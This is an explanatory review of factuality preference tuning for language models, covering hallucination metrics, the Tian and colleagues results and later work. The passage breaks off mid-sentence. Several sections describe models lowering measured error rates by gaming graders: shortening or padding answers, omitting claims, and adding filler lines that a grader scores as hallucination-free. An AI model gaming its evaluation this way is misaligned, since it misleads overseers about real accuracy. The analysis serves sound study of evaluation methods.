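# How far factuality preference tuning reduces errors in long answers, and how far the gains carry over

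## How false claims in long answers are counted and trained against

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that often contains false statements, usually called hallucinations. These are hard to catch in long answers, such as a biography or an explanation of a disease, because only some of the dozens of claims are wrong. Factuality preference tuning is meant to reduce them. Developers have a model write several answers to the same prompt, use software to estimate which answers have a smaller share of false claims, and train the model to favour those. The method is cheap because no person has to check the facts.

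Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) reported the first results for factuality preference tuning in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, with 58% fewer errors on biographies and 40% fewer on medical questions. The meaning of such percentages depends on how the errors were counted.

### From a long answer to a list of claims

A long answer usually contains both true and false claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked people to break down biographies written by ChatGPT into separate facts, and found about 35 in each. About 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. If any error meant a score of zero, a biography that is two-thirds right would score the same as one that is one-tenth right.

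Min and colleagues split each answer into claims, which they call "atomic facts". Each claim is a short statement containing one piece of information. The sentence "Yo-Yo Ma, born in Paris in 1955, is a flutist" contains three claims, the last of which is false. Their measure, FActScore, is the share of an answer's claims that a chosen reference source supports, averaged over all the prompts the model answered. For biographies, the source is Wikipedia.

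Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the same team built an automatic grader. One language model splits the answer into claims. For each claim, the software retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and a second language model uses them to judge the claim true or false. The team reported that the grader's scores came within two percentage points of the human scores. That figure applies to a model's average over many answers, not to verdicts on single claims, and it depends on choosing the best version of the grader for each model. One version was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 for PerplexityAI, which searches the web.

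FActScore rests on three assumptions: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. These hold fairly well for biographies checked against Wikipedia. The second holds less well for medical answers, because a wrong dose counts the same as a wrong date of discovery.

By design, the measure also excludes prompts that the model declined to answer (ChatGPT declined 14% of them) and doesn't account for what an answer omits. Min and colleagues acknowledged that a model could score higher by abstaining often or stating fewer facts, and advised researchers to report the abstention rate and the average number of facts beside the score. The original software lowers the score of answers with fewer than ten facts, but some later studies, including *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), switch this penalty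 off.

Outside biography, much of what a model writes is advice, opinion or illustration, which no source could confirm. VeriScore, the other grader that recurs in this literature, therefore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning those that describe an event or a state in the real world (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024). It checks each claim against up to ten Google Search results. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the judge.

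VeriScore's grader puts contradicted and unconfirmed claims into a single "unsupported" class, so a low score does not necessarily mean that an answer contains many false claims. When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55%, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the rest. One claim that failed was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No search result mentioned these details together, but the claim could still be true. An "error" in this literature is therefore a claim that a particular grader could not confirm, and graders can disagree about the same answer.

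### The error rate and its arithmetic

The error rate is the share of an answer's extracted claims that the grader judges false or unsupported:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{false or unsupported claims}}{\text{all extracted claims}}$$

It is one minus the figure that many papers report as precision, or simply as the score.

Suppose training lowers a model's error rate from 25% to 10%. That is a fall of 15 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 60% (the fall divided by the starting rate, 15/25). Precision rises from 75% to 90%, a relative gain of 20%. All three figures are correct, but the 60% sounds the most impressive. The relative reduction also depends heavily on the starting rate. If the error rate fell 15 points from 60%, the reduction would be only 25%.

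An error rate also depends on how it is averaged. Most studies compute a rate for each answer and then average the rates, so an answer with three claims counts as much as one with sixty. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) reports an average precision of 45.0% over six test sets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. It also reports averages of 23.5 supported and 22.1 unsupported claims per answer, and dividing the supported claims by the sum of the two gives a precision of about 52%. Neither figure is a mistake, but readers should not expect an error rate rebuilt from published counts to match the published rate exactly.

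### The training recipe

The recipe has four steps, and Tian and colleagues' version is the plainest.

1. **Sample.** The model writes several answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ. Tian and colleagues drew ten per biography and six per medical question.
2. **Score.** An automatic grader gives each answer the share of its claims that hold up. Tian and colleagues used FActScore, and also tried a version with no reference source. In that version, software turns each claim into a question ("What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"), has a model answer it 20 times, and takes the share of the commonest answer as a measure of confidence.
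3. **Pair.** Any two answers to the same prompt form a pair, and the one with the higher score becomes the preferred answer. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so 296 training biographies gave up to 13,320 pairs, less the ties.
4. **Train.** The model first learns to imitate the sampled answers in general, and then learns from the pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO).

Factuality tuning can make a model less accurate when the preferred answers draw on information from outside the model. Lin and colleagues tried using, as preferred answers, biographies that the same model wrote with access to retrieved documents. These were more accurate than the biographies it wrote unaided, but training on them lowered its FActScore to 23.5%, compared with 41.6% when it wrote both answers in each pair unaided. Their explanation is that such training pushes a model to make claims beyond what it has learned.

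Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. Training adjusts the model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \quad \text{where } \Delta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

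Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over all pairs. The other terms work as follows:

- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen copy made before DPO began. The logarithm of their ratio, $\Delta(y)$, is positive if training has made the answer more likely than it used to be, and negative if less likely.
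- The subtraction means that only the gap between the two changes counts. The loss can fall even while both answers become less likely, so long as the rejected one drops further.
- $\beta$ sets how tightly training ties the model to the frozen copy. With a large $\beta$, a small shift in probabilities is enough to bring the loss down.
- $\sigma$, the logistic function, squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability of ranking the pair correctly. The negative logarithm turns that into a penalty, small for a confident correct ranking and large for a confident wrong one.

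At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so $\Delta$ is zero for both answers and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer while halving that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63. Rafailov and colleagues also show that each step gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

Facts enter the formula only through the choice of which answer to label $y_w$, and that label covers the whole text. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences, so DPO also raises the probability of false sentences in a preferred answer and lowers that of true sentences in a rejected one. The paper's variant of DPO leaves both out of the sum. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) likewise objects that labels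 for whole paragraphs give a model too little information about individual facts.

### Three ways to a lower error rate

An answer with 20 claims, 5 of them false, has an error rate of 25%. After training, the model might answer the same prompt in one of three ways.

The model might correct itself by replacing three of the false claims with true ones and leaving the rest alone. It might omit three false claims and, accidentally, one true one. Or it might write half as much, keeping to ten safe claims, one of which is still false.

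| Answer | True claims | False claims | Error rate | Relative reduction | F1 (K = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 5 | 25% | – | 0.75 |
| Correction | 18 | 2 | 10% | 60% | 0.90 |
| Omission | 14 | 2 | 12.5% | 50% | 0.78 |
| Shortening | 9 | 1 | 10% | 60% | 0.60 |

The corrected and shortened answers have the same error rate and the same relative reduction, although the corrected answer contains twice as many true claims. Correction raises the number of true claims, omission leaves it nearly unchanged, and shortening cuts it by six. Both counts are needed, because the number of false claims alone is lowest for the shortened answer and the same for the other two.

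DPO has the same difficulty during training. If each of the three new answers were paired with the original, the new answer would be preferred every time, and the label would not show why. A model could also lower its error rate simply by stopping sooner. Min and colleagues found that claims late in a biography are markedly less accurate than early ones, probably in part because training text repeats the early ones (nationality, profession) most often. Chen and colleagues point out that an answer with one correct fact and an answer with fifty correct facts both have perfect precision, but the first is far easier to produce. When they built DPO pairs, they accepted only pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than about 10%, because the more accurate answer tends to be shorter.

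VeriScore, shown in the last column of the table, tries to penalise brevity. It is the harmonic mean, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, of precision $P$ and a stand-in for completeness, $R = \min(S/K,\,1)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $K$ is the median number of claims that the tested models make on that kind of prompt. With $K$ at 20, the shortened answer scores below the original. However, $K$ reflects how much other models wrote, not how much the question called for. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours longer outputs, and Chen and colleagues instead report the number of supported claims beside the precision.

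Even a full set of counts doesn't show whether a model corrected its errors or whether its claims answer the question. A model could reach 18 true and 2 false claims by deleting three errors and adding three easy truths on some other point. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many accurate facts about immigration law. To check relevance and general quality, the researchers then had a second language model compare each answer with one from the untrained model.

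### The test sets that recur

Five collections of prompts supply most of the results.

- **Biography** asks for a short life of each of 183 people, whom Min and colleagues chose to span nationalities, professions and degrees of fame.
- **FAVA** comes from Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, who gathered 200 information-seeking prompts from four sources; the studies of factuality tuning use 141 of them.
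- **AlpacaFact** consists of the 241 instructions that Lin and colleagues picked out, using a language model, as calling for facts from a general set of about 800.
- **LongFact** contains questions that GPT-4 wrote to draw out answers of several paragraphs about particular objects or concepts; Chen and colleagues use 250 of them.
- **ANAH**, by Ji, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *ANAH*, covers people, events, places and things in English and Chinese, and Gu and colleagues test on 177 questions from its enlarged version.

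Unlike the others, ANAH grades each sentence as a whole. Its grader labels the sentence as accurate, contradicted by the reference document, unverifiable, or free of factual content. *ANAH-v2* (Gu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) counts sentences without factual content as free of hallucination, so a closing line such as "I hope my reply is helpful" raises an answer's score. A single wrong detail also makes an otherwise correct sentence count as a hallucination. ANAH and FActScore percentages are therefore not on the same scale.

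## The first reported reductions, on biographies and medical questions

The 58% and 40% figures come from tests of small models on two kinds of prompt. Tian and colleagues used Llama-1 and Llama-2, two generations of open models from Meta, in versions with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They asked the models for one-paragraph biographies of well-known people and for answers to medical questions such as "What are the common symptoms of a stroke?"

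The study has two main versions, a 2023 preprint and a paper at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. The 58% and 40% figures come from the preprint. The conference version has new test sets and new results for almost every model.

### Prompts, pairs and comparison models

In the preprint, the biography prompts covered 296 people for training and another 59 for testing. The medical set had 150 conditions for training and 50 for testing, with six questions about each. Six answers to a question make 15 pairs, so the medical training set had up to 13,500 pairs, close to the 13,320 for biographies. None of the test people or conditions appeared in training, but the test prompts were of the same kind as the training prompts.

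According to the conference version, GPT-3.5 generated the prompts and Llama-1 generated the training answers for both sets. The Llama-2 models were therefore trained on an older model's answers, whereas the usual method trains a model on its own.

The researchers ranked the pairs in two ways. The first used FActScore, with GPT-3.5 extracting the claims and a small Llama model checking them. The second used the model's confidence, which can help estimate whether a claim is true if the model is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident.

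Suppose Llama-1, asked 20 times when Yo-Yo Ma was born, answers 1955 in 14 cases and 1953 in 6. The 1955 claim scores 0.7. The researchers also tried an alternative score, expected confidence, which is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If the model is well calibrated, this is the chance that an answer drawn at random is correct. The two scores led to error rates within three percentage points of each other in every test in the conference version. With a cheaper method that checked only the names in an answer, 25.8% of Llama-1's claims in biographies were false, compared with 18.1% when whole claims were checked.

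FActScore also marked the test answers. For medical questions, GPT-3.5 judged whether each claim was relevant, and only relevant true claims counted as correct.

The study compares the tuned models with four alternatives:

- **Imitation only** is the model after it has learned to imitate the sampled answers, but before it has learned from pairs.
- **ITI** (inference-time intervention) shifts the model's internal activity, while it writes, in a direction associated with correct facts.
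- **DoLa** (decoding by contrasting layers) chooses words by comparing the predictions of the model's later and earlier layers.
- **Llama-2-Chat** is Meta's own chatbot version of Llama-2.

The table gives the average number of true and false claims per answer, with the published error rate in brackets.

| Model | Biographies, preprint | Biographies, ICLR | Medical, preprint | Medical, ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
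| **Llama-1** | | | | |
| Imitation only | 13.8 / 12.2 (43.2%) | 13.5 / 6.5 (30.4%) | 10.8 / 6.3 (37.0%) | 10.0 / 6.9 (40.0%) |
| ITI | 11.7 / 6.7 (33.1%) | 13.7 / 5.2 (27.0%) | 8.9 / 5.2 (36.7%) | 10.3 / 8.0 (46.2%) |
| DoLa | 11.8 / 3.8 (24.6%) | 12.4 / 4.7 (26.3%) | 8.0 / 5.9 (42.4%) | 9.2 / 5.6 (36.0%) |
| Tuned, FActScore | 14.8 / 3.8 (18.8%) | 14.5 / 3.7 (18.8%) | 10.9 / 4.5 (29.3%) | 12.6 / 4.2 (25.4%) |
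| Tuned, confidence | 10.6 / 2.9 (21.7%) | 9.7 / 2.4 (18.1%) | 12.3 / 6.9 (35.8%) | 11.5 / 5.6 (33.2%) |
| **Llama-2** | | | | |
| Imitation only | 12.2 / 5.2 (29.9%) | 13.5 / 6.5 (31.3%) | 11.8 / 6.8 (36.5%) | 10.7 / 6.2 (37.3%) |
| ITI | 18.5 / 5.8 (24.0%) | 13.3 / 5.6 (28.8%) | 11.0 / 4.1 (27.0%) | 9.4 / 4.3 (31.0%) |
| DoLa | 13.4 / 5.8 (30.4%) | 13.3 / 6.5 (31.6%) | 9.7 / 4.4 (31.0%) | 9.9 / 6.1 (37.3%) |
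| Tuned, FActScore | 17.1 / 2.0 (10.5%) | 19.3 / 2.8 (12.0%) | 12.5 / 3.5 (21.7%) | 13.3 / 3.0 (19.1%) |
| Tuned, confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 (15.4%) | 11.7 / 3.5 (21.7%) | 11.4 / 4.8 (29.6%) | 12.9 / 5.3 (29.4%) |
| **Llama-2-Chat** | | | | |
| As released | 19.0 / 6.4 (25.2%) | 21.4 / 6.3 (22.6%) | 9.6 / 5.5 (36.4%) | 9.6 / 6.7 (38.1%) |
| DoLa | 21.0 / 5.2 (19.8%) | 22.3 / 5.8 (20.7%) | 11.5 / 8.3 (41.8%) | 11.5 / 6.7 (37.6%) |
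| Tuned, FActScore | 19.9 / 4.1 (16.9%) | 20.0 / 4.4 (17.9%) | 9.4 / 5.3 (31.8%) | 11.9 / 6.2 (33.3%) |
| Tuned, confidence | 20.9 / 4.8 (18.8%) | 19.1 / 5.0 (20.5%) | 10.3 / 5.7 (35.5%) | 12.6 / 7.2 (37.3%) |

Training on FActScore pairs gave each model its lowest error rate in every column except the ICLR biographies for Llama-1, where confidence pairs did slightly better. Training on confidence pairs, which needs no outside source of facts, also did better than imitation alone in all eight comparisons.

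DoLa is applied while a model generates text, so it can be used with a tuned model. In the conference version, adding it to the FActScore-tuned models lowered the error rate in three of four cases, for example from 19.1% to 17.0% for Llama-2 on medical questions. The exception was Llama-2 on biographies, where the rate rose from 12.0% to 12.7%.

### Where 58% and 40% come from

The headline compares Llama-2-Chat with the Llama-2 that learned from FActScore pairs. In the preprint, Llama-2-Chat had an error rate of 25.2% on biographies and the tuned Llama-2 had 10.5%. On medical questions the rates were 36.4% and 21.7%. The relative reductions are therefore:

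$$\frac{25.2 - 10.5}{25.2} = \frac{14.7}{25.2} \approx 58\%, \qquad \frac{36.4 - 21.7}{36.4} = \frac{14.7}{36.4} \approx 40\%$$

Both error rates fell by the same number of percentage points. The relative reduction is larger for biographies only because Llama-2-Chat made fewer errors on them to begin with, so it doesn't show that the method works better on biographies than on medical questions.

The choice of people also affects the error rate before tuning. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% to 16% as its biographies covered rarer people. Tian and colleagues chose well-known people with Wikipedia pages, so their results provide little evidence about obscure ones.

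### Two models with different starting points

The factuality-tuned Llama-2 and Llama-2-Chat both start from the same base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. Meta spent several months turning this model into Llama-2-Chat, as *Llama 2* (2023) describes. Its researchers first trained it on 27,540 annotated examples of helpful and safe answers. They then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Tian and colleagues instead taught the base model to imitate short biographies or medical answers, then trained it on the factuality pairs.

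The difference between the two models therefore reflects all the training they did not share, including the imitation step and all of Meta's chatbot training. The study's numbers allow two other comparisons, each between a model and the one it was directly trained from. The table gives relative reductions in the error rate, calculated from the published rates.

| Comparison | Biographies, preprint | Biographies, ICLR | Medical, preprint | Medical, ICLR |
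|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat and tuned Llama-2 (the headline) | 58% | 47% | 40% | 50% |
| Llama-2 before and after learning from pairs | 65% | 62% | 41% | 49% |
| Llama-2-Chat before and after tuning | 33% | 21% | 13% | 13% |

In the headline comparison, a Llama-2 model tuned specifically for biographies was far more accurate at writing them than Llama-2-Chat, the general chatbot built on the same base. Llama-2-Chat was the obvious model to compare against because Meta had prepared it for use. But it also has to handle every other kind of request, and the study did not test whether the tuned Llama-2 could.

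Comparing Llama-2 before and after training on preference pairs isolates the effect of preference tuning, because the model has already learned the answer format before this step. In this comparison, errors fall by more than the headline figure on biographies and by about the same on medical questions, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing a weak model for comparison.

The last row matters most to a developer who already has a chatbot. Tuning Llama-2-Chat cut its error rate from 25.2% to 16.9% on biographies and from 36.4% to 31.8% on medical questions. These reductions are real, but they are about half and a third of the headline figures, respectively. Tian and colleagues reported them in a separate table as evidence that factuality tuning can add to RLHF. All three comparisons are legitimate, but it would be a mistake to quote 58% as the improvement to expect from tuning an existing chatbot.

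It is unclear why the chatbot gained less. Its earlier training may have made its behavior harder to change, or the training answers, which Llama-1 wrote, may have been too different from its own. The study did not distinguish between these explanations.

The preprint's 13% reduction in the error rate on medical questions is uncertain because it doesn't match the reported claim counts. The tuned chatbot averaged 9.38 true and 5.25 false claims per answer, which would give an error rate of 35.9%, hardly lower than the 36.4% before tuning. The published rate is 31.8%. Averaging the error rates of individual answers could explain the gap, although the rates in the preprint's other chatbot rows match their counts. The conference version again found a 13% reduction on a new test, which makes the figure more credible.

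### What changed in the conference version

For the ICLR version of their paper, Tian and colleagues used a test set of 125 people instead of 59 and 100 medical conditions instead of 50, with one question per condition. They trained on 288 people and 150 conditions, and used another 50 people and 45 conditions for validation (checking the model during development). The abstract reports error reductions of 53% on biographies and 50% on medical questions.

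The abstract's figure of a 53% reduction on biographies doesn't match the paper's own results. Llama-2-Chat had an error rate of 22.6% and the tuned Llama-2 had 12.0%, a reduction of 47%. The abstract probably gives the share of the error rate that remained, since 12.0 is 53% of 22.6. The same mistake would make no difference on medical questions, where the rate fell by about half, from 38.1% to 19.1%.

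The reported reductions also vary across other versions of the work. In a 2023 workshop abstract, Tian and colleagues put them at over 50% for biographies and 20–30% for medical questions. *From Pre-Trained Language Models to Useful AI Systems* (Mitchell, 2024), the doctoral dissertation of one of the study's two lead authors, repeats the 58% and 40% figures, but its tables, taken from the conference version, give 47% and 50%.

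Those two figures are the better estimates for the headline comparison because they are based on more people and more medical conditions. The differences between versions also roughly show how much such results can vary. The released Llama-2-Chat model did not change between versions, but its error rate went from 25.2% to 22.6% on biographies and from 36.4% to 38.1% on medical questions. The imitation-only Llama-1 changed far more, falling from 12.16 false claims per biography to 6.54, while the tuned Llama-1 stayed at about 3.7. As a result, the reduction from tuning Llama-1 shrank from 56% to 38%, almost entirely because the imitation-only model did better the second time. The result tables give no margins of error.

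The conference version also includes a first test of whether gains carry over between the two tasks. The researchers trained Llama-2-Chat on one set of prompts and tested it on the other. Medical training lowered its error rate on biographies from 22.6% to 20.4%, a relative reduction of 10%. Biography training lowered its error rate on medical questions from 38.1% to 36.5%, a relative reduction of 4%. These reductions are no larger than the shifts in Llama-2-Chat's baseline scores between the two versions of the paper.

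### Checks by people and by GPT-4

Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to rank the training pairs and to score the test answers. A model could therefore have learned to raise its score, for example by writing claims that FActScore tends to rate as correct, without becoming more accurate. The researchers checked for this problem, called reward overoptimization, in two ways.

In the first check, people hired through Prolific, an online platform for recruiting study participants, reviewed 25 answers from each of two versions of Llama-1, one trained only by imitation and the other tuned on FActScore pairs. Each person received a prompt, an answer and the title of the relevant Wikipedia article, then counted the claims in the answer and how many were wrong. The table shows the share of claims judged correct.

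| Task | Judge | Imitation only | Tuned | Relative reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | People | 58.2% | 84.6% | 63% |
| Biographies | FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 76% |
| Medical | People | 66.2% | 83.8% | 52% |
| Medical | FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 58% |

Human participants also found large improvements on both tasks, so the gains are not just an artefact of FActScore. The relative reductions they found were somewhat smaller than those measured by FActScore. They judged 15.4% of claims in the tuned biographies to be wrong, about twice FActScore's 7.9%. The difference could reflect mild overoptimization, or chance in so small a sample. The participants also made their own lists of facts, so the two percentages have different denominators.

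The human check is a poor guide to the size of the gain, because the answers checked were not typical of those in the main tests. By FActScore, the imitation-only Llama-1 was 66.9% correct on the sampled biographies but 56.8% correct in the preprint's main results. On medical questions, it scored lower on the sample (53.4%) than in the main results (63.0%). The tuned model scored higher on the sample for both tasks. Tuning therefore cut medical errors by 58% in the sample but by only 21% in the preprint's full test. The conference version reprints the human results unchanged beside its new tables.

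The human check also didn't include Llama-2 or Llama-2-Chat, the two models compared in the headline result. Reviewers confirmed only that the same method works on an older model.

For the second check, GPT-4 counted the factual errors in answers from three models: one trained only by imitation, one tuned on FActScore pairs and one tuned on confidence pairs. Its average counts closely tracked FActScore's, and both counts were lower after tuning on FActScore pairs. The comparison rests on only six averages, one for each model on each task. It also uses error counts rather than error rates, so a model could improve its result by writing less.

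### Changes in style

In the preprint, Tian and colleagues also describe the tuned models' sentences as simpler and more direct, with less storytelling. GPT-4 rated the FActScore-tuned models' answers as less conversational than the imitation-only models' in 77.5% of 40 comparisons for Llama-1 and 65.6% of 32 for Llama-2.

Mitchell reproduces two of Llama-1's biographies of the Indian businessman Mukesh Ambani. The imitation-only version opens with his birth, which it wrongly places in Mumbai, and moves on to his education and career. The tuned version correctly gives his birthplace as Aden, but only after describing his company and fortune. It also leaves out his education.

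Errors remain after tuning, as two biographies of the film director Greta Gerwig show. The one from the imitation-only Llama-1 includes a made-up spell at the San Francisco Art Institute and a made-up Tony nomination for directing. The tuned model's biography omits both and adds her correct year of birth. But it wrongly lists an Oscar nomination for best actress for *Lady Bird*, which she directed and did not act in, and it mentions the same two earlier films twice.

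The conference version used GPT-4 to compare the fluency of each method's answers with that of answers from imitation alone, on 100 samples. GPT-4 chose the model tuned on FActScore pairs in only 33% of cases, the one tuned on confidence pairs in 75%, and DoLa in 16%. So tuning on FActScore pairs, which gave the largest gains in accuracy, made the writing less fluent by GPT-4's judgment, while tuning on confidence pairs, which gave smaller gains, made it more fluent.

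### Limits that the researchers state

Tian and colleagues acknowledge that two tasks cannot represent all the uses where accuracy matters. They tested only models with seven billion parameters, and suggested that larger models and more factuality pairs might reduce errors further. They also left open how best to combine these pairs with the rewards used in ordinary chatbot training.

Ranking by FActScore works only where good reference texts exist and software can find the right one, which may rule out specialised subjects. Confidence ranking needs no reference texts, but it produced smaller gains in most of the tests.

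Mitchell adds that, in both cases, factuality tuning isn't suited to adding new information. It encourages a model to state what is true according to the data it has already learned from, so when a fact changes, a tuned model can keep giving the old one.

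## Three readings of what the training changes

If factuality tuning adds no new facts to a model, as Mitchell argues, the fall in errors must come from how the model uses the facts it already has. Some researchers think tuning makes a model more reliably state what it knows. Others think it teaches the model to give less detail where it knows little. A third, more skeptical view is that the model only learns what a safer answer looks like for the kind of prompt it was trained on, and changes little elsewhere.

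### Better use of existing knowledge

Tian and colleagues start from earlier research on short questions, which found that a model's uncertainty helped predict when its answer was wrong. They take this as a sign that models "internally represent the limits of their knowledge" and that tuning can teach a model to act on those limits.

Their explanation for why a model that holds the right fact might state a wrong one starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Suppose a model always answers "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" with "idk, probably Paris?" It is right, but it incurs a large penalty whenever the training text words the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many wordings and many cities, including wrong ones, incurs a smaller penalty, but it will sometimes name the wrong city even if Paris is its most common answer. Preference tuning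 can then move probability back towards Paris without teaching the model anything about Yo-Yo Ma.

The best evidence for this in their study is that tuning on pairs ranked by Llama-1's own confidence also reduced errors, so Llama-1 must have held some information that separates true claims from false ones. It is less clear how the tuned model used that information. In the preprint, it made fewer true claims per biography as well as fewer false ones, so it may have dropped doubtful claims more often than it corrected them.

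Later work supports the premise that models contain more knowledge than their answers show. *Inside-Out* (2025) compares two ways of ranking possible answers to a question, one based on the probabilities a model gives to words and the other on its internal computations. The internal ranking revealed more knowledge in all three models, by an average of 40%.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it after reading the original passage up to that point. They count it as known only if the model can also answer four questions about it, two of which ask for the fact in reverse. A model might name the place where Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts,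 yet could not recall 25–33% of them unless they first wrote out some reasoning.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that further training could unlock such facts, though they did not test factuality tuning. Their results support this reading less well for the small models that most tuning studies use, because smaller models leave more facts unencoded, and better recall cannot supply a fact the model never encoded. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) similarly claims that larger models gain more because they hold more knowledge for tuning to draw out.

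### Gu and colleagues' graph of topics

Gu and colleagues go further and propose that tuning changes how topics are related inside the model. They picture the model's knowledge as a graph, where each node is a topic with its information and each edge reflects how closely the model associates two topics. In this picture, a hallucination occurs when an answer about one topic gives information that belongs to a neighbouring one. For instance, a model might begin a biography of Yo-Yo Ma correctly but then give his birthplace as Baku, where another famous cellist, Mstislav Rostropovich, was born.

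They write the idea as:

$$\frac{1}{D(\phi(u), \phi(v))} \;\propto\; P(u \to v) \;\approx\; P(v \to u)$$

Here $\phi(u)$ is the list of numbers the model uses to represent topic $u$, $D$ is the distance between two such lists, and $P(u \to v)$ is the probability that an answer about $u$ slips into information about $v$. The closer two topics are, the more often the model confuses them. Tuning on $v$ makes slips from $v$ to $u$ rarer. If slips are about equally likely in both directions, answers about $u$ should improve too, even though $u$ never appeared in training.

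That symmetry is a doubtful assumption. An answer about an obscure cellist seems more likely to include details about Yo-Yo Ma than an answer about Yo-Yo Ma is to include details about the obscure cellist.

Gu and colleagues directly measured the distance between the model's representation of each topic and its representations of the people and things named in the two answers, using 200 of their training pairs. After tuning, the average distance fell by 1.97 for preferred answers and rose by 4.09 for rejected ones. This fits the hypothesis, but DPO had trained the model to favor those same preferred answers over the rejected ones, so the result is weak evidence about topics outside the training set. Their evidence for other topics comes from experiments in which training on nearby topics helped more than training on distant ones.

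*From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) presents a related theory of supervised fine-tuning, the imitation step, in which learning a fact adds an edge to the graph. In this theory, the advantage of training on familiar facts disappears when test questions differ enough in meaning from the training data. This kind of graph is therefore compatible with gains that carry over only to questions close to the training data.

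### The best-of-256 test

Gu and colleagues also reason that, if tuning merely made good answers more likely, the untuned model should catch up given enough attempts. They sampled up to 256 answers to each ANAH question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before and after tuning with Mask-DPO, and kept the highest-scoring answer each time. The table gives the average score of the answers they kept, as the percentage of sentences the grader counted as free of hallucination.

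| Attempts per question | Before tuning | After tuning | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.79 | 70.67 | 22.88 |
| 16 | 73.38 | 89.80 | 16.42 |
| 32 | 76.30 | 90.53 | 14.23 |
| 64 | 76.93 | 92.81 | 15.88 |
| 128 | 79.42 | 93.47 | 14.05 |
| 256 | 80.98 | 94.09 | 13.11 |

The lead shrinks by almost half but never disappears. Gu and colleagues conclude that tuning changed the structure of the model's knowledge as well as the probabilities of its answers.

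That conclusion doesn't follow, because a change in probabilities alone can produce a lasting lead. Suppose a hard question calls for five sentences, and each sentence independently has a 20% chance of being true before tuning and a 40% chance after. A single answer would score 20% on average before tuning and 40% after, while the best of 256 answers would score about 78% and 99%. The lead is still about 20 points because all five sentences must be true for a perfect score, and 256 attempts are too few for the untuned model to achieve that reliably.

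Mathematics problems are different because the checker tests only the final answer, and one correct answer in 256 attempts is enough. Gu and colleagues contrast their finding with *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024), where they say scores before and after training converge. That paper's published figures don't show this. Its best method raised a small model's success rate on school mathematics from 41% to 48% with one attempt, and from 72% to 80% when one correct answer in 96 attempts was enough.

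*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer case of convergence. With enough attempts, its untrained models overtook the trained ones, by about 9% on one mathematics benchmark at 128 attempts. But this study too counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, which is much easier than getting every sentence of a long answer right.

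A further problem is that the same grader, ANAH-v2, labelled the training pairs, picked the best of the 256 answers and supplied the final score. A model that had learned to exploit ANAH-v2's mistakes would keep a lead however many attempts the other model had. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and checked ordinary single answers with FActScore. The score rose from 19.4% to 25.6% under FActScore, compared with a rise from 49.2% to 77.5% under ANAH-v2. They did not repeat the best-of-256 test with FActScore.

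Part of the tuned model's lead could also come from leaving information out. In the ordinary test, its answers had about a quarter fewer sentences. One answer, about the Māori pendant called a hei-tiki, leaves out the greenstone that the original answer correctly mentioned. It calls the pendant's purpose "not well-documented", although the reference document describes a fertility symbol. It also ends with a line like "I hope this helps", which is the kind of line that raises an ANAH-v2 score. A fairer test would use a different grader and compare answers with similar numbers of true claims.

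### Restraint where knowledge is thin

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, ask what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. Some of the examples used in fine-tuning call for facts that the model lacks. It can't easily learn the right answer to each of these, but it can learn the one response that does best across all of them, which they call a "blind guess":

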